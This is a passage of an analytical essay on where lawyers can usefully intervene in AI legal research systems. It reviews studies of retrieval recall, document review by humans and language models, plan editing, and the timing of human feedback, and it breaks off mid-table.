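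*Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a very small test on Ontario's residential tenancies statute. The search found the right section for 24 of 27 questions, but the best system gave the exact citation for only 13. It sometimes picked another section from the search results, or named the right section but left off the subsection. A lawyer who adds an authority at a checkpoint should still check that the report cites it for the right point.

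### How much there is to gain from deleting

Deleting a passage helps only if the model would otherwise have used it. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split AI answers into single factual claims and traced each one to the passages behind it. Their English questions covered the EU's data protection regulation, and their French questions covered Luxembourg's civil code. For the French questions, only about a third of the passages that keyword search supplied to GPT-5 were relevant, but only 3.7% of the claims in its answers were both wrong and based on an irrelevant passage. For the English questions, the share was 1.4%.

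With a search based on embeddings, the shares were 10.3% and 8.6%, so deletion helps more when the search is poorer. The benefit also depends on the model. In *VELD-QA*, two older Gemini models lost 20 to 26 points even when the search had found every page they needed. In 87% of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, probably because of the extra material alongside.

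Das and colleagues trace far more wrong claims to relevant passages. Such claims make up 47.5% of GPT-5's claims in English and 28.7% in French. The researchers take this as a sign that models misread or overgeneralise good sources. That probably overstates the problem, because their method counts a claim as wrong if it is missing from the reference answer. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per English answer, and many of those missing from the reference answer may be accurate. Some are surely real misreadings, but the study can't separate the two.

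These figures suggest that a lawyer short of time should look for missing passages before tidying the list. However, both test sources are single statutes, so they contain no overruled cases or decisions from the wrong court. Magesh and colleagues found inapplicable authority behind 23% to 38% of hallucinated answers. In case law, deleting one overruled judgment may matter more than deleting ten irrelevant passages.

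Some false claims are not based on any passage, so editing the list of passages would not directly remove them. In their separate study of hallucination on the same questions, Das and colleagues counted these claims in each answer. The system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 gave 44 answers with at least one such claim, and 26 of those had exactly one, so the lawyer at final review is often looking for a single unsupported statement among many sound ones.

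### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose 20 authorities matter to a question, the search retrieves 15 of them, and the writing model uses 90% of the relevant passages it receives. On average, 13.5 authorities would then reach the report.

A lawyer at the checkpoint now adds two of the five missing authorities. If the writing model receives both, the report will contain an average of

(15 + 2) × 0.9 = 15.3 authorities.

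If the system passes on only one of the two, the figure is

(15 + 1) × 0.9 = 14.4.

Losing one addition between the checkpoint and the writing stage halves the benefit, from 1.8 authorities to 0.9. This could happen in a system like LexGenie, which searches again for each heading after the lawyer finishes editing.

The 90% rate is close to the one comparable measurement, from Das and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5's answers included about 87% of the relevant claims in the passages from keyword search. Using 87% in the example changes the averages only slightly, to 13.1 authorities without the lawyer's additions and 14.8 with both. The assumption that the model uses every passage at the same rate is more doubtful. A search may miss a judgment that discusses the issue in unusual terms, and the writing model may then fail to use it for the same reason. If the model used added passages only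 half the time, the two additions would raise the average from 13.5 to 14.5.

Final review could make a similar contribution. The model left out an average of 1.5 of the 15 authorities it received, and a lawyer who restored them all would bring the report's total to 15. Software could make this easy by listing every approved passage that the draft doesn't cite, but the list would not include the five authorities that the search missed. If a lawyer found all five at the checkpoint, only 18 of the 20 authorities would reach the draft, and the lawyer would need the final review to recover the other two.

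The example counts only whether each authority appears in the report, not whether the report describes it correctly. It also gives all 20 authorities equal weight, though one controlling judgment may matter more than the other 19 combined.

### Changing the outline

Researchers edited plans before today's report generators existed. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Narayan and colleagues trained a model to list the names it would mention before writing a summary. They deleted any name that did not occur in the source article, then had the model write from the shortened list. The resulting summaries were more faithful to the source by both automatic scores and human ratings. This is close to a binding edit on a plan, although the deletions followed a simple rule and the source was a single article.

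*LexKeyPlan* (T.Y.S.S and Quero Hernandez, 2025) describes a system that takes the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and the court's reasoning so far, and tries to write the next paragraph. It first produces a plan, a list of keyphrases for the legal concepts the paragraph is likely to need. It then uses the plan as a search query, and writes from the case, the plan and the search results. Changing the plan can therefore affect the text in two ways, by changing which passages are retrieved and by guiding the writing directly.

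The table gives scores for factual consistency with the paragraph the court wrote, where higher is better. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, with and without training for this task.

| Method | Trained for the task | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| No plan or search | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Plan only | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Search only | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Plan and search | 0.75 | 0.58 |

These rows use embedding-based search and, for the trained model, the better of two planning methods. With training, the plan added 0.09 over search alone. Without training, it added nothing with embedding-based search and 0.03 with keyword search.

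The quality of the plans may explain this. Of the trained model's keyphrases, 42% appeared in the court's next paragraph, compared with 18% for the untrained model. But training also taught the model to write from a plan, so it isn't clear which change produced the gain. Lawyers would want to know how well an ordinary model writes from a good plan supplied by someone else. T.Y.S.S and Quero Hernandez mention that users could adjust the plan or the retrieved documents, but their experiments use the model's own plans. No lawyer judged the output, and a paragraph can state the law correctly without resembling the court's.

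Meituan's more recent *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a general research system in which several AI planners search the web and each propose a plan. Another model merges the plans, a critic looks for gaps, and a reviser fills them. The final plan sets out what each section must cover, with research questions, required names and possible sources. Separate agents then research and write the sections. A human checkpoint would fit naturally at the stage where the critic and reviser work.

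Meituan, a Chinese technology company, saved the plan at four stages and generated a report from each version. One AI judge measured the share of the task's scoring criteria that each plan covered, and another scored the resulting report.

| Plan | Criteria covered by the plan | Score of the final report |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.8% | 81.7 |
| Three planners, merged | 60.5% | 85.1 |
| After one round of criticism and revision | 63.1% | 84.3 |
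| After two rounds | 62.5% | 84.9 |

Merging the plans raised coverage by 6.7 points and the report's score by 3.5. The first round of criticism added another 2.7 points of coverage, but the report scored slightly lower. With only one report per question at each stage, that small a drop may be chance. Even so, once the plan was fairly good, making it more complete did not reliably improve the report.

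One possible reason is that the research agents find some of the missing material themselves. The reports did well on the scoring criteria even though the plans fully covered only 54% to 63% of those criteria. The two columns use different scoring methods, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that an outline limits a report less than it might seem. A lawyer could spend ten minutes adding points that the system would have found anyway.

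In another test, Meituan removed or simplified parts of the system one at a time. Simplifying the planning process lowered the average score on two benchmarks by 4.4 points, while removing the final editor lowered it by only 0.6. This gives some support to working on the plan early. It is weaker evidence about human final review, because the editor mainly dealt with overlaps and conflicts between sections, using facts already in the draft, while a lawyer would also open the cited sources and look for new ones.

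In two cases in the report, individual additions appeared in the final text. For a review of AI in portfolio management, the critic identified a paper missing from the plan, "Deep Portfolio Theory". The reviser added it, and the final report included a passage on it. For a review of AI and the labour market, the reviser added a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, and the final text included the study's main result.

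The second report still scored only 11.43 out of 100. It ran to more than 121,000 characters but left out two studies that the scoring criteria required, and neither was in the revised plan. The critic had improved the plan but missed its most serious gaps. A lawyer can make the same mistake by adding a good authority under a familiar heading without noticing that another heading is missing.

Models seem to keep to the headings they receive, since raters gave LexGenie's sections and some of the German commentaries high marks for this. But headings are easy to follow, and the marks don't measure how often a report covers each authority and sub-issue that a lawyer has put in the outline, which would be more useful to know.

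### Changing the order

Most writing models receive their passages as one long text. The model processes each word using the words before it but not those after it, so an early passage has the advantage that it can influence how the model processes everything that follows. Text near the end has a different advantage, because it is closest to where the model starts to write.

A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues gave the "lost in the middle" problem its name. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), the study found that models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 were most accurate when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, and markedly less accurate when it was in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with a similar title, attributes the pattern largely to training. Tasks that require a model to recall distant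 text favour the beginning, tasks that rely on recent text favour the end, and training on both produces the dip in between. It also found that the effect weakens as models become more complex.

Some newer tests still find that a passage's position matters. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions that combine images and text, moving only the correct passage and keeping the others in the same order. It found that models favoured passages near the beginning. It also cites earlier work in which the favoured position differed between model families. Putting the leading judgment first is probably safest, but a lawyer can't assume that it will help with every model.

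The most relevant result for lawyers comes from *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), which gave models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film, and moved the negative one through all ten positions. In models of four different sizes, the negative review had less influence in the middle than at either end. The legal equivalent would be one adverse judgment among nine favourable ones. However, the paper measured shifts in the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, and it notes that such shifts may not show in the answers themselves. A lawyer might therefore move the adverse judgment to the top and see no change in the text.

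Order seems to matter less when the list is short. Cengiz compared two search methods, and one put the governing article first about 20 percentage points more often. The method with the worse ranking still led to correct citations as often as supplying the article directly. The Gemini model received at most ten articles, so it could apparently find the right one anywhere in the list. It is a small model from 2026, and stronger ones may handle longer lists.

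Reordering therefore looks like the least valuable edit to a list of passages, at least when the list is short and the model is recent. It may be worth doing when there are dozens of passages, or when one contradicts the rest. But it can only help if the writing model receives the passages in the lawyer's order, and LexGenie's search for each heading produces a new ranking.

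## Studies of legal search: whether lawyers notice what is missing

Adding a missing authority looks like the most valuable edit a lawyer can make to a list of passages, but the lawyer first has to suspect that something is missing. Most research on whether lawyers notice such gaps concerns document review, the stage of a lawsuit when lawyers search a large collection of emails, reports and other records for those relevant to the case. Document review differs from research for a report in several ways, but in both the lawyer must judge the results without seeing what the search missed.

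### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a database built for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. It held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, and ran on STAIRS, IBM's full-text search software. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into keyword searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who rated each one as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant.

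The lawyers could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents and considered all of that 75% essential to the defence. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met this target.

Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents the lawyers saw were relevant.

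To measure recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of all the unretrieved documents would have contained almost none. The researchers instead sampled randomly from groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to contain a higher share of relevant ones. If 10% of the sample from a group of 1,000 documents was relevant, for example, the group held about 100 missed documents. The lawyers rated the samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. Other relevant documents could have been outside the chosen groups, so true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

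The main cause was vocabulary. The lawyers wanted every document about an accident, but people who might be blamed for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A device called "trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

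Narrowing a search made things worse. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word and a 50% chance of thinking of another, and the words appear in 70% and 60% of the relevant documents. If these chances are independent, a search that requires both words will find a given relevant document with a probability of

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%.

The computer scientist Gerard Salton disputed the paper's pessimistic conclusions about full-text search. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) summarises his objection that the searchers could have found more by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking, though they would also have retrieved more irrelevant results. He may well be right, but the lawyers had no reason to ask for broader queries because they thought they already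 had enough.

Embedding search should reduce the vocabulary problem, though it may still fail to connect "air truck" with "trap correction". Recall today is probably much higher than 20%, but a lawyer still can't determine it by looking at the results.

### Why an incomplete list can look complete

A lawyer can work out a list's precision by reading it, but not its recall. If 16 of 20 retrieved passages are relevant, recall is 80% when the database holds 20 relevant passages and 20% when it holds 80, and the list could be the same in both cases.

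The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study missed relevant documents even though they had worked on the case from the beginning. When the researchers gave them some of the same documents again, they rated them almost exactly as before. They could recognise a relevant document when they saw it, but could not bring to mind the thousands of pages they hadn't been shown. The paralegals' searching did not explain the missed documents either. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves for five requests, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance with so few requests.

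People outside law make the same mistake. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

One response would be to show the lawyer an estimate of recall. Hoenkamp and van Vugt (2001), in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction*, tried something similar with 32 volunteers and a simulated search engine. Some results came with a pie chart of made-up figures, presented as the share of relevant documents found. When people hadn't found what they needed, a low figure made them less satisfied with the results but no more likely to continue searching. The volunteers were doing everyday web searches, and a lawyer who could be sued over a missed case might react differently. Still, a checkpoint that shows an estimated recall of 60% should probably also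 offer a way to look for the missing documents.

### Deleting a passage is easier, but reviewers disagree

A lawyer needs only the passage and an understanding of the question to decide whether to delete it. Even so, lawyers often disagree about whether the same document is relevant.

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used a document review from Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. The US Justice Department had asked for documents, and 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. Two teams of five experienced reviewers later reviewed a random sample of 5,000 of those documents without seeing the original decisions. Two commercial software systems classified the whole collection. The table treats the original decisions as correct.

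| Second review | Agreement with original | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Human team B | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| Software system C | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| Software system D | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |

Agreement of 76% is low for this sample because the original reviewers had marked only 9.8% of it as relevant. Someone who rejected every document without reading it would have agreed with them 90% of the time. A more useful measure is overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of about 16% between each team and the original review, and 28% between the two teams.

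The scores depend heavily on whose judgment counts as correct. Oot, then a senior litigator at Verizon, settled the disagreements between the teams. Measured against the resulting judgments, one team had 77% recall and 61% precision, and the other had 84% recall and 56% precision.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since lawyers can read a request broadly or narrowly. But Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant emails from the energy company Enron that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged 65% of the rejections to be plain errors and only 4% to be debatable. In one of the errors, a reviewer rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am, although the request covered the destruction of documents.

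The same article compared manual review with technology-assisted review, in which people label some of the documents and software uses those labels to find or classify the rest. Across five requests, the assisted reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the manual reviews. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. The authors also chose the two teams most likely to do well out of eleven, and Cormack's own university team handled four of the five requests. The results therefore show that assisted review can do better than manual review, but not how often it does.

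### Language models against human reviewers

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR, with a conventional review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, which made the test harder than spotting a topic. In the conventional review, software ranked the documents by likely relevance and junior lawyers decided which were relevant. An expert's blind review of 1,000 random documents provided the correct answers.

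The AI tool had higher recall than the conventional review (88% compared with 64%) but lower precision (29% compared with 39%). Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI review took one lawyer 18 hours, while the conventional one took 24 people 1,123 hours.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) showed that the comparison was uneven because the junior lawyers could reject what the older software found, while nobody filtered the AI tool's choices. When the researchers applied the junior lawyers' decisions to both, recall was 59.5% for the AI tool and 64% for the older software. Without those decisions, recall was 88% for the AI tool and 97% for the older software.

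This is the closest evidence on what deleting passages at a checkpoint can do. The juniors rejected about a third of the relevant documents that the AI tool had found. In return, human screening usually improves precision, a trade-off that Grossman and Cormack (2021) also describe. The figures are rough because they come from one lawsuit and only 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample. The juniors may also have read the request differently, rather than simply making mistakes.

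The expert was not a perfect standard either. The researchers later showed him the AI tool's reasons for disagreeing with him on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI's reasons were correct or merely persuasive, and nobody tried to persuade him to reverse his "relevant" decisions. A checkpoint that displays a model's reason for including each passage would raise the same question, because the reason could stop a lawyer from deleting a good passage or persuade the lawyer to keep a bad one.

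In two other studies, language models also did at least as well as human reviewers. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared aiR with human decisions on 1,600 documents from a real matter. The published version reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. Results were more mixed when the tool had to assign documents to particular issues, which is closer to sorting passages under headings. *Better Bill GPT*, by Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), compared models and people at checking individual charges on law firms' invoices. The best models reached an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 81%, and the best group of people reached 43%. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company. Checking a bill against rules is also a narrower task than judging whether a case matters.

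If models are this good at judging whether a passage is relevant, a lawyer at a checkpoint may add little by judging every passage again. The lawyer may be more useful checking the few passages the model classifies with low confidence and looking for relevant passages missing from the list.

### What to expect from specialists and newcomers

A specialist should be good at both edits. Someone who has practised immigration law for twenty years will recognise an overruled case and may notice at once that a leading judgment is absent. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study knew their own case well and still missed most of the relevant documents, but they were searching 350,000 pages of company records. A legal field usually has far fewer leading authorities, and its specialists use them repeatedly, so they should be much better at naming the missing ones, though probably less so with recent or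 obscure decisions.

A lawyer new to the field can remove a passage that is plainly about something else, but adding missing cases is much harder because the newcomer has no list of expected cases to compare with the results. Deletion also carries more risk. In the earlier worked example, a search found 15 of the 20 authorities that mattered. If a newcomer deleted a third of the relevant ones, as the junior lawyers in effect did, ten would remain, and the newcomer would have to find all five that the search missed just to get back to 15.

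That is a pessimistic case, because the juniors were working through tens of thousands of documents, and a lawyer with 20 passages can read each one properly. But irrelevant passages seemed to do little harm to GPT-5's answers in the component tests, so a newcomer who is unsure about a passage should probably keep it. A case known to have been overruled should be removed.

None of these studies compared specialists with newcomers at a checkpoint, so these are predictions. A later section covers trials of a related skill, in which people check finished legal text written by AI.

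### Ways to look for what is missing

In the Verizon study, a second independent search found relevant documents that the first had missed. Each human team found about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked relevant, and together the two teams found 71.5%. The two software systems together found 72.1%. But only 17% of the documents that either human team marked relevant had been marked relevant in the original review.

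Two searches can also give an estimate of what both missed. If A and B are the numbers of relevant items that each search found, and C is the number that both found, the estimated total is

A × B ÷ C.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches miss things independently, which the Verizon figures can test. Of the 488 documents that the original reviewers marked relevant, team A found 238, team B found 263, and both found 152. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 412, which is 76 too few because some documents are hard for everyone and the teams tended to miss the same ones. A lawyer should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

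These teams judged the same documents rather than running separate searches, so the gain from a second search could be larger or smaller. A reworded question in the same search engine is likely to miss many of the same documents. A keyword search in another legal database would be more independent.

A language model could write the second search, but its search may find less than an expert's. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) tested models on keyword searches for medical reviews, which aim to find every study on a question. The models' searches had average recall about 15% lower than searches written by people, a much smaller gap than an earlier study had found. But the value of a second search depends on how many new items it finds, and one with lower recall could still find several.

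Document reviewers often run an elusion test, in which they count the relevant documents in a random sample of those the software rejected. In the Redgrave study, the sample contained no relevant documents, so the tool reported 100% recall for the conventional review, whose true recall was 64%. The software had found the missing documents, but the junior lawyers had rejected them, so they were never in the set that the test sampled.

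ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant, and a sample suggests that another 80,000 relevant documents were left unread. Recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents the reviewers read show that only 225,000 of those they accepted are relevant, and that they wrongly rejected another 300,000. Recall is really 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The article's writer works for a document review vendor, but US judges in litigation over Uber and over insulin prices have also refused to accept a sample of the unread documents alone.

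A passage checkpoint should therefore include a second look at what the lawyer deleted and a check of what the software never showed. Random sampling is a poor way to find relevant passages the software missed. If a database of 100,000 paragraphs contains 40 of them, a random sample of 500 will include none about four times in five. Reading the 50 paragraphs ranked just below the cut-off is more promising because relevant ones are more likely to be there, which is also why Blair and Maron sampled from the richest groups. If several are relevant, the lawyer should keep going down the list.

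Lawyers can also look for missing cases by following citations. If six of the retrieved judgments cite a case that is not on the list, the lawyer should probably read it. The lawyer can also look up later decisions that cite the leading judgment, which may reveal that a court has limited or overruled it. Following citations does not depend on vocabulary. Blair and Maron used a similar approach when they searched for documents on "trap correction" that the paralegals had missed. The name of the device's inventor led them to documents that used a different term. This is only an anecdote about company records, so it is weak evidence of how many authorities a citation check would recover. The method is also least useful for new decisions, which few courts have had time to cite.

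**Comparing with an official guide.** The European Court of Human Rights' guide has headings for the three subjects that LexGenie's report on LGBTI rights omitted. The same comparison would work on retrieved passages. Software could list every judgment that the guide cites and the search did not return, and the lawyer would only have to decide which ones matter. Lawyers would then need to recognise relevant material rather than recall it, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were good at recognising it. However, the evidence is a single report, and a guide can be out of date or may not exist for the topic.

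### How legal research differs from document review

In document review the collection is fixed, so researchers can have an expert label a sample of it and calculate recall. A lawyer writing a report can always search another database, and may find that the answer depends on a statute or foreign judgment that nobody thought to include. Even perfect recall within LexGenie's database would not show whether relevant material exists outside it.

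In document review, the request also stays largely the same, and reviewers give each document a yes or a no. In research, the question changes as the lawyer reads. A paragraph on time limits may look irrelevant until another judgment shows that the claim could be late. Early deletion is therefore riskier than it appears from the document review figures, which is a reason for software to let the lawyer restore deleted passages.

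Some missing passages also matter more than others. If a court has repeated a principle in thirty judgments, a report may need only one or two of them, so a search with 20% recall could still cover every point of law. But if a single judgment creates an exception, a search could miss it even with 95% recall. A better measure for a report would count the legal points for which the search found at least one good authority. Someone would first have to list those points, and the outline is the closest thing to such a list that a lawyer has at a checkpoint.

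## Experiments on timing: input before, during or after writing

A lawyer who knows that a case is missing can add it while the system is still collecting passages or correct the finished report. No one has compared the two in legal research, but four experiments on other AI tasks addressed similar questions. Three varied the stage at which an AI system received outside input. The fourth always provided the input after the first draft and measured what the revision damaged. Only one of the four relied on real people for its main results, and those results were the least favorable to early input.

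### Editing a plan before the system carries it out

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online crowd workers used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or setting an alarm. The assistant wrote a plan as a numbered list of steps, then turned each step into an action in a simulation. Three of the six initial plans were correct and three had a flaw.

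One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, but could not control what followed. A second group had to accept the plan but could approve or change each action as it came up. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the task produced the right result.

The last four columns of the table give the share of participants who got the right result. Some edited plans have a range of scores because two groups could edit.

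| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
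| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. All three correct plans got worse, and in the alarm task this led to worse results. The assistant set the right alarms for 95% of people when it worked alone, but for only 75% of those who edited the plan and then left it to run. The differences in average accuracy between the four groups were not statistically significant.

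Editing did help with the currency task. The user wanted to make two trades, but the plan put both in one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. People who could check only the actions failed every time, because they had no way to add a step. Those who could edit the plan could fix the problem by clicking a "split step" button, and a tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result.

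In the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this, but checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. In a legal report, a missing heading is like the missing step, and a good source that the writing model misstates is like the wrong itinerary.

People who edited the plans were no better at judging them than people who did not. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted the answer as right if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. All four groups were right about half the time. Someone who trusted every original plan would also have been right half the time, since half of those plans were flawed. Among people who saw a flawed plan and could not edit it, between 79% and 97% trusted it. One participant who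 found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It made people less confident in the plans, but they still couldn't pick out the flawed ones. This is relevant to the worry that a lawyer who has approved an outline will trust the report too much.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study came out. Even with a plan that scored 5, it produced the wrong result about a third of the time (235 of 717 cases). The experiment therefore can't show how much a good plan helps a model that can follow it. Newer models also write better plans, so people have fewer errors to fix and a greater chance of making a good plan worse. The finding about trust probably depends less on the model, since a newer model's mistakes are likely to look at least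 as plausible.

Other features of the experiment also limit how far its results apply to lawyers. The participants were not experts, and they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. Scores depended partly on format, because a plan that broke the rule of one action per step could score no more than 2. No such rule applies when a lawyer deletes an overruled judgment. On the other hand, the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm from editing may have been a little greater than the table shows.

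In the user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), more advanced tools made editing a plan feel easier but did not improve the final plans. The hard part was checking that a change fitted the rest of the plan. The paper recommends previewing how an edit would affect the connected steps before applying it. Similarly, when a lawyer rewords a heading, a legal research system could show which passages the new wording would add or drop.

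### Early advice, late advice or both

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late input more directly. The system takes an idea for a machine-learning study, searches the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper in 23 stages. The researchers ran it on ten topics with seven levels of human involvement. Each completed paper received a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counted as acceptable.

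| Level of involvement | Stages with input | Valid papers | Mean score | Acceptable papers, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late only | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three checkpoints | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
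| Targeted ("CoPilot") | All six of the early and late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-step | All 23 stages, mostly just approval | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptable papers as a share of valid ones, which gives 37.5% for early input and 50% for late input. But late input produced only six valid papers. Across all ten topics, early and late input each produced three acceptable papers, while input at both ends produced seven.

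Early and late advice fixed different problems. In one case, early advice cut a planned experiment from 240 combinations to 60, few enough for the system to complete. Late advice kept the paper's conclusions within what the results supported, but it could not help when the experiments had produced no usable results, because the system would not write a paper without them.

On one topic, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on a small sample. Working alone, it reported the same result for all eight, with zero error and zero variation. The paper passed the automatic check for invented numbers because the zeros were the experiment's actual output. With targeted advice, the system checked whether the methods gave different results and produced a usable comparison. A legal report could fail similarly if its citations were all accurate but it didn't answer the client's question.

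These results seem to favour a few well-chosen checkpoints over approval at every stage. However, Liu and colleagues used scripted expert advice instead of live participants, and some of it was very well targeted. In the example above, the advice was to check for the very problem that had spoiled the automatic run, and a real reviewer might not have thought to ask for that check.

The section on this experiment also doesn't say who judged the papers. For the one topic that the paper describes in detail, the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 came from the system's own quality check near the end of the process. If that check produced all the scores, they are harder to interpret, because some levels of involvement included advice at that stage. The four levels that list this advice each averaged above 5, and the other three averaged below 5. The advice may have improved the papers, or it may have influenced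 the scores more directly.

Step-by-step approval also gave an odd result. Every level received the same advice at the stages it covered, so step-by-step approval should have included all the targeted advice, yet it scored about two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that approving the less important stages added noise, but the difference could also be luck, since they ran each topic only once at each level. In a separate test on the same ten topics, they ran the system three times without advice and kept the best paper. This raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than every level of involvement except targeted advice. Differences of about a point between levels could therefore easily be chance.

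The paper's intervention counts are also inconsistent. Its results table lists six for targeted advice and 23 for step-by-step approval, while the text gives 19 and 29, so targeted advice appears to need far fewer interventions in the table than in the text.

An earlier experiment also suggests that brief advice at the right stage can make a large difference. In *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) found that their system got a complex study wrong in 90% of automatic runs. It produced accurate papers when a person added two or three one-sentence comments, usually while it was writing the analysis code. They report only three papers made this way, so the evidence is close to anecdotal.

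### Answering the system's questions

In the experiments described so far, the input consisted of edits, approvals or advice. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead let the AI ask questions. It tested seven models as deep research agents, which plan a line of research, search the web and write a long report. An agent could stop to ask one or two questions at a time, once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing.

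GPT-5.1 gave the answers as a simulated user, standing in for a person giving feedback. Each of the 100 tasks had an existing report as its target, which the simulated user could read. Feng and colleagues scored the agent's report on five measures of how well it matched the target in meaning, structure and coverage. The table gives the average of the five.

| Model | Without questions | With questions | Gain | Change in cost per report |
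|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 3.37 | +$0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 4.96 | +$1.233 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 6.43 | +$0.359 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 5.29 | +$0.039 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 7.97 | +$0.083 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 5.71 | −$0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 10.96 | +$0.005 |

Every model improved, by 6.39 points on average. Input from the user improved 74.4% of reports but made 19.9% worse, even though the user was well informed. The weakest model gained the most and the model with the highest starting score gained the least, which suggests that today's stronger models might gain less. The added cost was small except with Claude, where reports became more than twice as expensive. These figures cover only model fees, and a law firm would usually spend far more on the time a lawyer takes to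 answer.

More questions did not always bring a larger gain. Grok paused with a question about once per report and gained nearly 8 points, while Gemini did so more than three times per report and gained 6.4.

To study timing, Feng and colleagues tested two models on 30 of the tasks, allowing questions at only one stage or at every stage.

| Stage with questions | Gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain for Llama 4 Maverick |
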